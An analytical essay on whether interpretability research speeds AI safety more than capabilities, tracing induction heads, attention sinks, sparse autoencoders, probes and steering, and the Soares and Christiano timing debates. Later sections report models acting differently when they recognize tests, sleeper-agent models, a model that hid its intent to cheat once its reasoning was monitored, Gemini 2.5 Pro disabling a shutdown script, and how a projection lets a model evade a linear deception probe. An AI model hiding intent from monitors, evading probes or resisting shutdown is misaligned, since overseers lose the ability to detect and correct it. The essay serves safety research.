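Companies have since released language models that combine Mamba with attention. In March 2024, two years after the induction-heads paper, AI21 Labs released Jamba, a large language model that alternates Mamba layers with attention layers. In October 2025, three and a half years after the paper, IBM released Granite 4.0, a family of models for businesses, some of which use Mamba's successor for most of their layers. Neither was among the most capable models of its time, and the leading developers publish too little about their designs for outsiders to know whether their flagship models use anything similar.

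Researchers still use the tests. *Geometric SSM* (2025) introduces a harder induction-head test, in which the model must use a sequence of tokens, not just one, to determine what to recall. *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* (2026) proves that a two-layer combination of Mamba and attention can solve selective copying for every possible input.

The researchers drew on the discovery of induction heads, and said so, but it seems likely that they would have reached something like Mamba without it. Several of them were already trying to make state space models work for language, associative-recall tests already existed, the gate was an old idea, and combining state space layers with attention worked well without H3. The discovery may have sped up their work by some months by showing them where to look, but nobody can measure how many. Potts counts this line of work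 as a clear success for interpretability and writes that the discovery "led to better state space models", which is a stronger claim than the papers support.

### Attention sinks

A second line of work began when developers tried to save memory on very long texts by deleting the oldest tokens from a model's working memory. The output got much worse as soon as the first tokens were deleted. In September 2023, Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues explained that this happens because many attention heads put a large share of their attention on the first token, whatever it is. They called such tokens attention sinks.

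The cause lies in how attention distributes its weight. A head gives each token a score s and converts the scores into weights:

weight of token i = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

A head's attention weights always add up to 1, so they have to go somewhere even when no token is relevant, and training often puts them on the first token. Xiao and colleagues found that keeping the first four tokens in memory was enough to prevent the collapse in performance. Their method ran up to 22 times as fast as the usual workaround, which recomputes the recent text for every new token.

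Later designs remove the need for a sink. One solution adds a term to the denominator:

weight of token i = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(b) + Σ exp(sⱼ))

where training sets b for each head. Suppose there are three tokens, all with a score of 0. Under the first formula each gets a third of the attention. If exp(b) is 20, each gets 1/23, so the weights add up to only 13% and the head has little effect. OpenAI used a bias of this kind in gpt-oss, the pair of open-weight models that it released in August 2025 (open-weight means that anyone can download the trained network). Another solution multiplies a head's output by a gate between 0 and 1. Researchers on Alibaba's Qwen team reported in 2025 that such a gate improved accuracy, made training more stable and almost eliminated attention sinks, and the company used it that September in Qwen3-Next.

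This finding therefore went from publication to models from major developers in about two years. It is less clear that interpretability research led to the change. In July 2023, two months before Xiao and colleagues published, the programmer Evan Miller had proposed adding 1 to the same denominator, which amounts to fixing b at 0. He wanted to remove extreme values that make models hard to compress. The bias in gpt-oss might well exist even if nobody had studied attention sinks. It is also hard to tell how much the bias itself contributes, because OpenAI changed many things at once and published no comparison without it.

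Whether this case counts depends on how broadly one defines interpretability. Potts says the study of attention sinks and unusually large internal values has led to "numerous fundamental improvements". He concedes that much of that work was informal and relied on intuition and trial and error, but he counts it as interpretability. Under a narrower definition, interpretability means reverse-engineering a network's algorithms, and this work is mostly engineers investigating their own bugs. A researcher deciding whether to publish a feature inventory can't learn much about its risks from such work.

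### Why few of these gains last

Chan, who had co-written the April 2023 post, later argued that H3 shouldn't change anyone's mind very much. Earlier papers had credited interpretability for capability advances, but as far as he knew, none of those advances had contributed to state-of-the-art models or persisted as models grew. He cited the "Bitter Lesson", an essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton arguing that simple methods with more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. When asked for exceptions, Chan named a few pieces of added structure that had lasted, including better ways of representing each token's position in a transformer.

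H3 fell behind newer transformers, which fits his argument. Mamba fits it less well because companies still use it, though usually with attention added back. Potts replies that a design informed by interpretability doesn't have to build in human knowledge. He gives the same example that Chan gave as an exception, in which researchers studied how transformers represent position, found that the original method scaled badly, and replaced it with methods that helped make today's very long contexts possible. The two disagree mainly about whether the work behind the lasting improvements counts as interpretability.

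In a 2023 debate among alignment researchers, another sceptic asked for a single substantial state-of-the-art advance that transparency research had decisively influenced. Someone suggested Hyena, provided it could handle long contexts as promised. Models did later gain long contexts, but Hyena doesn't appear to have been the main reason. The classifier that Zeiler and Fergus found in 2013 is a better example, though it comes from a time when a small team could lead the field by adjusting one network.

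The sceptic also proposed settling such arguments by applying a safety technique to a model and measuring whether its general abilities improve along with its safety. This test would detect a direct insight, but it would have missed the effect of the induction-heads paper, which made no existing model more capable and had its influence through what other people built afterwards.

### A range for the capability lag

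The two lines give similar timings:

| Finding | First design to use it | First release in a large model |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads, March 2022 | H3, after about 10 months | Jamba, after 24 months |
| Attention sinks, September 2023 | Same paper | gpt-oss, after 23 months |

The capability lag ends only when a result makes frontier systems more capable. None of these releases clearly meets that standard, so two years is closer to a minimum than an average for results that improve capabilities by motivating someone else's design. Most such results never improve frontier systems, but for those that do, a lag of two to four years seems reasonable.

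This range could be wrong in either direction. Both cases are included because people noticed them, and the range may miss longer delays because a finding that took a decade to improve capabilities would be harder to trace to its source. It may also miss shorter delays, because a company that quickly applies a finding in secret leaves no public record. Both cases date from a time when people did nearly all the research, and AI systems that run experiments themselves could shorten the delay.

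The debugging route has a much shorter lag. If a tool works, its makers can use it the same day, and other developers can adopt it without designing or training a new architecture. Result A's 36-month lag is therefore plausible for a finding that inspires new architectures, but Result B's 12-month lag may be too long for a good debugging tool. If AGI is less than two years away, a debugging tool could still bring it closer, while a finding that inspires new architectures will probably do little to.

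### How large the speed-up is

The evidence for g is much weaker than the evidence for the lag. Nobody has measured how much an interpretability result sped up capability work, so the best available method is to convert reported reductions in computation into time. A model with half as many parameters needs about half the computation to train on the same text. Mamba matches transformers twice its size, so its advantage is equivalent to roughly one doubling of computing power, or six months at the growth rate in Gan's calibration. Hyena's 20% reduction in computation is equivalent to about two months.

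These figures are upper limits because they assume that gains in small models carry over to the largest ones, that developers adopt the design everywhere, that computing power is all that matters, and that interpretability deserves all the credit. If it deserves only a fifth of the credit for Mamba, the same share that H3's new layer had in its hybrid, the six months saved become about five weeks. With AGI ten years away and a capability lag of two years, saving five weeks corresponds to a g of about 1.3%, and saving the full six months to a g of about 6.7%. An estimate of zero is also defensible, since the researchers might have reached the same design just as quickly without the finding. Result A's g of 20% is far larger than any in this record.

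Others have guessed at the effect of the whole field. In the comments on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, one participant thought publication norms like those under discussion could change the pace of capability work by around 10%. Another doubted that more than a few individuals had a substantial effect on it. Neither had data, and both guesses could be right if many small contributions add up.

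Bushnaq, Hobbhahn and Chan all suspected that interpretability has done little for capabilities mainly because it is still immature. If they are right, g may not stay small. Their explanation is hard to test, because any result that doesn't advance capabilities can be taken as further evidence of immaturity. It would become less convincing if interpretability began to clearly improve safety without producing capability gains.

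Even if the field doesn't change, a few interpretability results could account for most of its effect on capabilities. Suppose one result in 50 speeds up capability work by 20% and the rest have no effect. The average speed-up per result is then 0.4%, but there is a 55% chance (0.98^30) that none of the first 30 results has any effect. Seeing no speed-up from 30 results would therefore be only weak evidence against large effects.

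The average across past papers is also the wrong figure for a researcher who knows her result is unusual. Someone who has fully solved superposition can look at what her solution would let an engineer do. Hobbhahn and Chan thought a solution that gave researchers a method for sparsely coding a network's concepts would be less likely to advance capabilities than a fundamental insight into transformers that let them decode overlapping features everywhere in a network.

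## How interpretability results improve safety, and how long it takes

The commenter who thought a solution to superposition would be most valuable if AGI were close assumed that safety researchers could use it quickly. Sparse autoencoders are a partial solution, so their history gives some idea of whether that assumption is realistic. Probes, which don't require solving superposition, reached practical use more directly.

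### From superposition to a pre-release audit

Anthropic's researchers ran into superposition soon after they began studying language models in 2021, as Amodei recalls in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). In September 2022 they published experiments on toy networks that showed when superposition occurs. In May 2023, Anthropic's *Interpretability Dreams* still named superposition as the challenge the team was trying to resolve.

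In October 2023 Anthropic reported that a sparse autoencoder could separate the concepts, or features, in a one-layer language model. By May 2024 it had applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and found more than 30 million features, which it labeled with help from another AI system. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, Anthropic had found at most about 3% of those in Sonnet.

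A list of features doesn't show whether a model is dangerous, and Amodei concedes that a gap remained between theory and practical value. To help close it, Anthropic ran a blind audit, which it reported in March 2025. One group trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated system that scored its answers. Four other teams, who didn't know what the model had been trained to do, tried to find out, and three succeeded. Amodei writes that some of them made productive use of interpretability tools. The team that failed was the only one without access to the model's internals, but it also lacked the training data, which the others could search for clues. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much the interpretability tools contributed.

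Researchers then used such tools on Claude Sonnet 4.5 shortly before Anthropic released it in September 2025. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, the model misbehaved 0% of the time on Anthropic's existing alignment tests. But it had become much better at recognizing tests and chose the most ethical action when it recognized one, so the score was weak evidence of how it would act elsewhere.

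A team led by Jack Lindsey corrected for this with a steering vector, a direction in the model's activations that researchers add or subtract as the model runs. To build one for awareness of being tested, they need only a pair of prompts, one that looks like a test and one that doesn't. In simplified form:

v = activations on the test-like prompt − activations on the other prompt

new activations = old activations − αv

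where α sets the strength. After Lindsey's team subtracted such a vector, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. That figure isn't necessarily the true rate, because the correction was only partial and because changing a model's activations can cause odd behavior of its own. But it showed that the 0% was misleading, which the behavioral tests alone had not.

According to Nanda's team, sparse autoencoders did no better than steering here, and the best steering vector came from a single pair of prompts. Three years after the toy-network experiments, an interpretability tool had clearly helped with a pre-release audit, but the most useful tool relied little on the work on superposition.

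Audits are also still unreliable. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of recent research, summarizes a study in which auditors caught models that sabotaged work openly. Automated auditing agents missed subtle sabotage on their own, so people had to read the transcripts to catch it.

### Where sparse autoencoders fell short

Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders before giving them lower priority. The researchers' prediction that a classifier built from a few readable features would work better on unfamiliar inputs than an ordinary probe turned out to be mostly false. The prediction was plausible, since a feature that represents harmful intent should still work where a mere correlate of it fails. The team reports similarly poor results on unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model.

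They partly blame how they measured progress. Their main score was the reconstruction error at a given number of active features, which measures the same trade-off that the training formula makes. A lower error was better, but nobody knew how low it had to be before an auditor could trust the features. The error matters because anything the autoencoder fails to reconstruct is also missing from the list the auditor reads.

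Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who wrote *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, has pointed out another way a list can be incomplete. Suppose a model behaves badly only when it sees a secret trigger, and researchers train the autoencoder on text without the trigger. The model never behaves badly on that text, so the autoencoder may not learn a feature for the bad behavior.

According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, sparse autoencoders are still a powerful way to discover things nobody was looking for, such as features that show whether a model has facts about a person or place. Nanda's team thinks that once researchers know what they're looking for, it works better to collect examples of it and study those directly.

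### Probes on live traffic

Linear probes date from 2016, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). In the simplest version, a probe multiplies the activations for each token by a set of weights, w, and averages the results:

score = (1/n) Σ w · xⱼ

where xⱼ is the list of activations at token j and n is the number of tokens. If the score passes a threshold, the probe raises an alarm. The model computes its activations anyway, so running the probe costs almost nothing.

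Anthropic tested this approach on deception with "sleeper agents", models that its researchers had trained to behave well until a trigger appeared. They built the probes from generic pairs of statements about whether the model was doing something dangerous, without any information about the trigger or the bad behavior. The probes scored above 99% on AUROC, which means that given one random case where the model is about to misbehave and one where it isn't, a probe ranks them correctly more than 99% of the time.

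This accuracy is less impressive than it sounds when deception is rare. Suppose a model deceives its user in one conversation out of 100,000, and a probe catches 95% of these cases but raises a false alarm in 1% of honest conversations. The probe would produce about 1,000 false alarms for every real case. Segerie was surprised by how well the probes worked, but wanted to know whether they would work on a model that nobody had trained to be harmful. A model that became deceptive by itself might represent its deception differently.

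Developers have made more progress on a related problem, detecting users who ask for help with weapons or cyberattacks. Anthropic had relied on separate language models to screen conversations. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes detected requests about biological weapons roughly as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model. They tested the probes on attacks written against other detectors, and warned that the probes might do worse against someone who targeted them directly.

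A cheap detector is most useful as a first filter, which passes suspicious conversations to a more accurate and expensive one. If C₁ and C₂ are the costs of the two detectors and f is the fraction of harmless conversations that the first one passes on, the average cost of screening a harmless conversation is

C₁ + f · C₂

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first built such a system without probes. Its first detector used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second detector uses 1 unit of compute, the system uses 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units on average, 77% of it from the first detector. Replacing that detector with a probe that uses almost no compute would therefore cut the total to less than a quarter of that. The final system used an eighth as much compute as the version without probes, so it must have saved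 compute elsewhere too.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its new classifier system adds about 1% to the cost of running a model, compared with 23.7% for the company's earlier one. Based on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the new system would refuse 0.05% of harmless requests, down from 0.38%. Cunningham and colleagues specify that this was a shadow deployment, in which the system runs on real conversations without acting on them. Testers made 198,000 attempts to break the system over more than 1,700 hours. They found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak, meaning a method that would get detailed answers to all of the forbidden questions.

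Google DeepMind has also put probes into use, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks on Gemini. Kramár and colleagues found that averaging over tokens fails badly on long prompts. Suppose that 10 harmful tokens score +10 each and 990 harmless ones score −1 each. The average is (100 − 990)/1,000 = −0.89, and the probe raises no alarm. Their solution was to average over every window of 10 consecutive tokens, giving more weight to the more relevant ones, and take the highest result. In this example that would be +10. The table compares how often three detectors missed an attack:

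| Detector | Short prompts | Very long prompts | Attacks rewritten as stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe with simple averaging | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Probe with 10-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a detector | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% |

The improved probe matched a full language model on short prompts, did better on very long ones, and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. But it missed twice as many attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. It also missed 26% of the attacks spread over several turns of conversation, while Flash missed 14%. When the team let the probe decide the clear cases and sent the uncertain 8% or so to Flash, the combination made fewer weighted errors than either detector alone, though the error bars were wide. Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt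 to the defense.

Combining the two detectors works because they make different mistakes. If each misses 20% of attacks and their mistakes are independent, only 4% of attacks get past both, compared with 20% if they miss the same attacks.

These probes protect against misuse by detecting users with bad intentions, and the model isn't trying to evade them. With AGI, people worry most that the model itself will be deceptive. The evidence that probes can detect a deceptive model comes mainly from models that researchers made deceptive on purpose.

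### How long the safety lag is

The first real uses suggest quite different lags for the two lines of work:

| Result | First real use in safety | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition in toy networks, September 2022 | Audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 3 years |
| Sparse autoencoder on a language model, October 2023 | The same audit | 2 years |
| Misuse probes in the laboratory, 2025 | Live traffic at two companies, by January 2026 | About a year or less |

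The lag is nearly ten years if counted from the invention of linear probes in 2016, but for most of that time no language model was capable enough for anyone to need such a monitor, so the delay is little evidence of how long a new probe would take. A well-understood technique can also be useful almost immediately on a new problem, as steering was in the audit.

A lag of zero to twelve months therefore seems reasonable for a probe or steering vector that detects or suppresses one known property, and two to three years for the first use of a new method of breaking a model into parts. Reliable use takes much longer. In April 2025, Amodei was willing to bet that interpretability would become a dependable way to diagnose even very advanced models within 5 to 10 years, or roughly 8 to 13 years after the toy-network experiments. Anthropic's goal was to detect most model problems reliably sooner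 than that, by 2027.

Both ranges come from successes. A method that never helped safety has no lag to measure, and there are many of these.

For Result A, the invented finding that resembles a superposition solution, the model assumed a safety lag of 12 months. That looks optimistic because methods like sparse autoencoders take two to three years to reach a first audit, although a full solution could spread faster now that audit teams and software exist. Findings that inspire new architectures had a capability lag of two to four years, which overlaps with that range. The commenter's claim depends on safety researchers being clearly first, and the record doesn't support that for superposition. If both lags are 30 months and AGI is two years away, the finding won't affect safety or capabilities before AGI arrives.

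Misuse probes are an easier case. They have a short safety lag, and a detector for weapons requests seems unlikely to make a frontier model much more capable. With g near zero, their net effect is positive at almost any date after the first few months. The size of that benefit is unclear because nobody has measured s for either kind of tool.

### What a deadline does to research choice

Amodei describes a race between interpretability and the intelligence of models. He thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, well before dependable diagnosis, which he estimated would take 5 to 10 years. He wanted more researchers to join the field, which would shorten the safety lag. He also wanted export controls on chips, partly because a lead of a year or two over China would let democracies delay the most powerful systems until the tools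 were ready. He thinks partial progress has value, as the model assumes, because each advance makes problems easier to find.

Nanda has lower expectations, and doubts that interpretability, or any other current approach, will make anyone highly confident that a superintelligent system is safe. An auditor can find evidence of deception but can hardly prove its absence, because the tools miss things and nobody knows how much of a model one must understand to rule it out. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him in 2025, reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious version of the field "probably dead". Nanda still wants interpretability as one imperfect layer of defense among several, and he told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes".

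His team's research strategy follows from this. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends choosing a problem that matters for AGI, finding a measurable task on today's models that stands in for it, and trying the simplest methods first. The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years and particularly values work that will be useful within two to five. It would recommend much the same approach if AGI were twenty years away, because it thinks researchers who get regular feedback make faster progress.

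Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defends the older goal of fully understanding neural networks. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he argues that AGI will probably be very different from current models, so safety researchers need knowledge that will still apply to it. An engineer who knows why a program works has a better chance of predicting when it will break than one who fixed it by changing settings until it worked.

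Gao points to progress in explaining model behaviors with fewer parts. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behavior of a language model with a circuit (a set of connected parts that produces the behavior) containing more than two dozen attention heads, with over 1,500 channels in total. His team now explains behaviors of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But it does this in new models that it trains to be easier to interpret, not in existing ones, and his next milestone is a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, a model from 2018. He says every current technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests of understanding that he and his colleagues can devise.

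So the pragmatic approach can help if AGI is a year or two away, while the ambitious one probably needs about a decade. One commenter who supports Gao's program says an agenda should count as "promising" if it could produce results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of AI labor. That labor could shorten the time needed, but nobody knows by how much.

To illustrate how these lags affect the choice, suppose a pragmatic project becomes useful after 6 months and makes safety work 2% faster, while an ambitious one becomes useful after ten years and makes it 50% faster. Suppose also that neither affects capabilities and that ordinary safety work again produces 10 points a month. If AGI is two years away, the pragmatic project adds 3.6 points and the ambitious one adds nothing. If AGI is twenty years away, the pragmatic project adds 47 points and the ambitious one adds 600. The ambitious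 project adds more if AGI is more than about 125 months away. That threshold is only five months after the project becomes useful, so it depends mostly on the ten-year lag and very little on the size of the benefit.

If AGI will arrive in either two years or twenty, and the ambitious project is certain to succeed, it's the better choice on average even when the twenty-year case is only 1% likely. If the project has a 10% chance of success, the twenty-year case must be at least 21% likely. Nanda's team also thinks that short timelines are the most important to influence. If a point of progress counts five times as much when AGI arrives in two years, the required probability rises to 58%. The disagreement therefore depends on whether full understanding is achievable and how much more early progress matters, as well as on when AGI will arrive.

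Critics of Nanda's position reject this way of choosing. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doubts that Newton or Darwin could have predicted the uses of their theories, and thinks that demanding a payoff within ten years leads researchers away from important discoveries. Nanda's team concedes that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and wants some of the field to continue it, but thinks too many researchers already choose it because they enjoy it. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that a field that measures itself by task performance may improve its scores without understanding the model.

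Ambitious research may also do more to advance capabilities as a side effect. Gao hopes that an interpretable GPT-1 would teach researchers how to make an interpretable GPT-2. That is close to the depth of understanding that Lucius Bushnaq thought would carry a high risk of capability gains. Probes and steering vectors are less risky in this way because they involve much less understanding of how the model works.

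### Segerie's critique and his second thoughts

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Segerie argued that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it, especially when dealing with deception. He also thought interpretability could be harmful overall.

He later reviewed his own essay and gave a rough probability that each claim had been correct. Sparse autoencoders had worked better than he expected, and he now gave the claim about overall harm only a 10–30% chance of being right. He also withdrew the warning that useful interpretability results would be too dangerous to publish. He wrote that even if sparse autoencoders became useful, they probably wouldn't improve capabilities much. But he left open the possibility of interpretability leading to a new and much more data-efficient way of building AI.

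He was less willing to give up his claim about usefulness, which he still thought was basically right, though he was no longer sure. He couldn't name a mechanistic technique that beat ordinary methods at a practical goal outside toy models. He now thought it slightly too strong to say that auditing deception with interpretability was out of reach, but he believed that auditing it without interpretability was much simpler.

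Later evidence counts against the broad version of this claim. Steering exposed a problem in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that behavioral tests had missed, and probes do some of a language-model classifier's tasks using a tiny fraction of the compute. But neither required reverse-engineering an algorithm, so a narrower claim about mechanistic interpretability has held up better.

One case that Nanda's team describes also supports Segerie. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The researchers only needed to read the model's written reasoning, not its activations, to see that it was confused about whether to finish its task or comply. When they told it that shutting down took priority, it always complied.

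### How a detector wears out

Hobbhahn and Chan warned that a model trained against a deception detector may learn to pass it while remaining dishonest. This could happen, for example, if the detector is a probe and the developer penalizes the model whenever the probe's score is high.

For a linear probe, the change that avoids the penalty can be small. The score at each token is w · x, and replacing x with

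x − (w · x / ‖w‖²) w

brings it down to zero. This alters the activations along just one direction out of thousands. If the model still needs the information that it used to store there, it can learn to store it along another. A model doesn't have to plan any of this, because training will find the change if it's the easiest way to reduce the penalty.

The clearest evidence comes from a related experiment that OpenAI researchers described in March 2025. Their model cheated on programming tasks and often wrote down its plan to do so. They had a second model read this reasoning and penalized the first for any sign of cheating. After enough training, the model still cheated at a significant rate but no longer revealed its intent. The second model read written reasoning, not internal activations, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly a probe would fail, but training against a probe would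 also reward the model for avoiding detection.

Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool than other classifiers, because it is easier to trick a model into giving a bad answer than to control its internal activations. Cunningham and colleagues had cautioned in 2025 that probes might be less robust under direct attack, because they are part of the model the attacker is trying to manipulate. Training is a much stronger force than an attacker's prompt, because it can change how the network represents everything, while an attacker can only choose the input.

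A serious argument for using these tools in training anyway is that finding a problem is of limited use if developers can't fix it, and ordinary training gives them little control over what a model learns. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, proposes using interpretability to guide what a model learns from each example. If this worked well, developers might be able to prevent deception instead of trying to detect it later. But Goodfire has a commercial interest in the idea, and better control over training would probably improve capabilities too.

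Some methods are less likely to teach a model to evade a detector. Nanda's team describes blocking the directions for unwanted concepts while a model learns a new task, so that it has to learn the task without them. This doesn't reward the model for getting past a detector, though it might still learn the unwanted concept along a different direction. Developers can also use a detector only to compare finished versions of a model and keep the best one. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* thinks this selection leads to hidden misbehavior more slowly than training against the detector does. That makes sense, because choosing the best of ten versions gives a model far fewer opportunities to adapt than thousands of training steps do.

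Another option is to train with one detector and keep a different one for testing. This works only if the model can't satisfy the first in a way that also defeats the second. Two linear probes trained on the same examples would offer little protection, because their weights would be nearly the same. The commenter hopes that a deeper understanding of the model would make detectors harder to evade and let developers correct a problem at its source. If so, the benefits of the ambitious approach might outlast those of simple probes, an advantage the calculation above leaves out.

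## What it costs to lose a month before AGI

The calculations for Results A and B subtracted 10 points for every month sooner that AGI arrived, whether AGI was two years away or ten. Most people who argue about capability externalities think some months are worth more than others, but they disagree about which months are worth the most.

### Soares's example

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, occasionally heard researchers say that their work advanced capabilities but advanced alignment more, and so was good on balance. He thought most such work did more harm than good, because it used up serial time.

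He gave the example of an AGI that takes 1,000 person-years of research to align. People can do 900 of those in parallel, in chunks of five years. That could mean 180 people working for five years or, more realistically, 1,800 people working for ten, if only a tenth of them do the job correctly and only half the time (1,800 × 10 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 900). The other 100 person-years consist of four chunks of 25 years each. Four people could do these in parallel and finish in 25 years, but adding more people wouldn't speed them up.

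If AGI is 26 years away, researchers have one year more than they need for the serial work. A project that brings AGI two years closer leaves them 24 years, one year too few. Soares calls this a death sentence, even if the project completes all 900 years of parallel work.

He doesn't say how much the same loss would matter at other dates, but it follows from his numbers. If AGI is 40 years away, losing two years leaves 38, which is still plenty. If AGI is 10 years away, researchers won't finish the serial work in any case, so losing two years makes no difference to that part, though it may set back some parallel work. The loss decides the outcome only if AGI is between 25 and 27 years away, so in this example the harm from lost time doesn't rise steadily as AGI gets nearer.

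Nobody knows how long the serial work really takes, and that uncertainty smooths the jump. The chance that losing d years is decisive is roughly

d · p(T)

where p(T) is the probability, per year, that researchers would finish the serial work just as AGI arrives. Suppose any duration from 10 to 30 years is equally likely, so that p is 5% a year within that range. Losing two years then costs a 10% chance of finishing in time, whether AGI is 15 or 28 years away. It still costs nothing at 8 years or at 35.

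Anyone who believes both that alignment needs decades of serial work and that AGI is close should think that losing a month now matters very little, because it was already too late. Soares did expect AGI sooner than his example requires. But he added that if humanity succeeds, it will probably be because there was more time than he expected, so it matters most to protect the time we have if AGI is far away. On that view, a capability externality does most of its damage when AGI is far away, which is the opposite of the usual claim.

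A trade is worthwhile if it shortens the serial work by more than it shortens the time until AGI. In the example, if a result cut each serial chunk from 25 years to 22 and brought AGI two years closer, researchers would finish in time if AGI had originally been at least 24 years away, rather than 25. For this reason Soares was much more positive about certain theoretical research on how minds and goals work. It might help capabilities too, but he thought its contribution to alignment was mostly serial. He also trusted the people doing it not to publish record-breaking models.

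### Whether interpretability is serial

Soares's clearest example of parallel work sounds a lot like interpretability. He wrote that enough people, given comprehensible models and good transparency tools, could study an artificial mind and work out what it is thinking. His clearest example of serial work was inventing the right concepts, which he compared to inventing general relativity. He suspected that a field sometimes has to train a new generation on half-right ideas before anyone sees how to replace them.

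A commenter replied that interpretability also has serial steps, such as learning how to interpret transformers at all, and that some of these may have to wait for better models. The commenter's example was image recognition, where researchers can read most of the filters in a large network trained on photographs but not those in a small one trained on handwritten digits. If interpretability steps often have to wait for better models, faster capability work sometimes lets the next step begin sooner.

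The work on superposition was largely serial. Anthropic went from toy networks to a one-layer model and then to a commercial one, and a bigger team couldn't have done all three at once. Labeling the millions of resulting features was parallel work, which Anthropic gave to another AI system. Work on probes is mostly parallel too, since one team can build a detector for weapons requests while another builds one for cyberattacks. Losing a year would therefore hurt the ambitious program of fully understanding networks more than it would hurt work on probes. A full solution to superposition would complete a serial step, so it is a better candidate for Soares's exception than most interpretability results.

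### Replies to Soares

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who also works on long-term risks from AI, asked Soares how much losing time matters. He wrote that almost everything people do has some effect on when AGI arrives, and that other effects often matter more, such as how the work changes the attitudes of those who will build it. The period he cared about runs from when people understand the basic shape of the technology that will lead to AGI until strong superintelligence exists. He thought each doubling of it could be worth around 0.5 to 1% of the value of the future.

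If a doubling is worth v and the period lasts L months, losing one month costs

v · log₂(L / (L − 1))

That comes to between 0.015% and 0.03% of the future if the period lasts four years, and between 0.06% and 0.13% if it lasts one. Here the loss does rise steadily as the period gets shorter. But a result that brings both ends of the period forward equally leaves its length unchanged, so it causes no loss by this measure. Another participant doubted there would be any such period, because he expected people to build superintelligence before they understood what it consisted of.

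Other replies questioned whether alignment needs a theory that takes 25 years to develop. One commenter thought Soares was right if success requires a comprehensive theory, but that a less rigorous craft might be enough for systems up to a certain level. Researchers could then use each aligned system to help align the next, as long as they stayed ahead of capabilities. In that case, losing a month would leave them less time for one step. That could still be fatal if it let capabilities overtake the craft, but it wouldn't ruin decades of work.

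Another commenter noticed that Soares took his examples almost entirely from mathematics and theory. Engineering is easier to divide among many people, which is why technology advances so quickly in wartime. Soares's defenders answered that alignment isn't yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows what a solution would involve even in principle. They agreed that an enormous number of engineers could help once somebody does.

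Since then, engineering has done well on narrow problems. Misuse probes, for example, went from the laboratory to live traffic in about a year without a theory of how minds work. But Soares was worried about the harder problem of knowing whether a system more capable than its makers has the right goals. Neither Neel Nanda's pragmatic team nor Leo Gao's ambitious one claims to have a method that would settle that with high confidence.

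A commenter in the same discussion asked whether building AGI also has a serial part. If it does, a result that only helps with the parallel part of capability work may hardly change when AGI arrives, however many engineers use it. The commenter suspected that Soares thought little serial capability work was left.

### Christiano's defense of RLHF

The most detailed argument about the harm of losing time before AGI concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards the kind of answers that human judges prefer. Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, as a first step towards harder alignment techniques. OpenAI later used it in ChatGPT, and critics said this safety research had helped start a commercial race. Christiano answered them in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023).

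He made what he called a wild guess that his work had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and had brought powerful AI closer by "a few days". The two figures agree, since 0.3% of 1,200 days is 3.6 days. He thought losing those days did little harm, because people did so little work on reducing AI risk in an average week of 2018.

A critic in the comments thought ChatGPT had been equivalent to an extra $10 billion of investment in AI. Christiano pointed out that this was only 2 to 5% of the critic's own figure for total investment, $200–500 billion, and might bring AGI one or two weeks closer. Overall, Christiano estimated that releasing ChatGPT brought AGI one to four weeks closer. The critic estimated eight to sixteen weeks, partly because he expected the extra money to go more directly towards AGI than most AI spending does.

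They also disagreed about how much of this to blame on RLHF. Christiano thought a chatbot trained on good sample conversations would have caused nearly as much excitement. The critic later offered Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, as a counterexample, because it behaved erratically and he believed Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Others blamed its behavior on poor training data.

Soares and Christiano disagree about how much losing even sixteen weeks before AGI would matter. Christiano expects researchers to do the great majority of effective safety work once they have systems that are close to dangerous, because only those systems will show realistic forms of deception. If he is right, a result's effect on safety depends on which stage of development it shortens.

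Suppose safety researchers make 5 points of progress a month with only weak models and 20 points a month with strong ones. A result that brings the strong models three months sooner, and changes nothing afterwards, loses 15 points of progress. A result that shortens the final stage by three months loses 60. But if researchers get faster for a reason unconnected with the models, such as steady hiring, both results remove the last three months on the calendar and lose about 60 points. RLHF shortened an early stage, so it seems to have lost little safety progress if that progress depends on better models, but much more if researchers get faster over time regardless of the models. An interpretability result that appears two years before AGI can only shorten a late stage, so it loses a lot of progress per month on either assumption.

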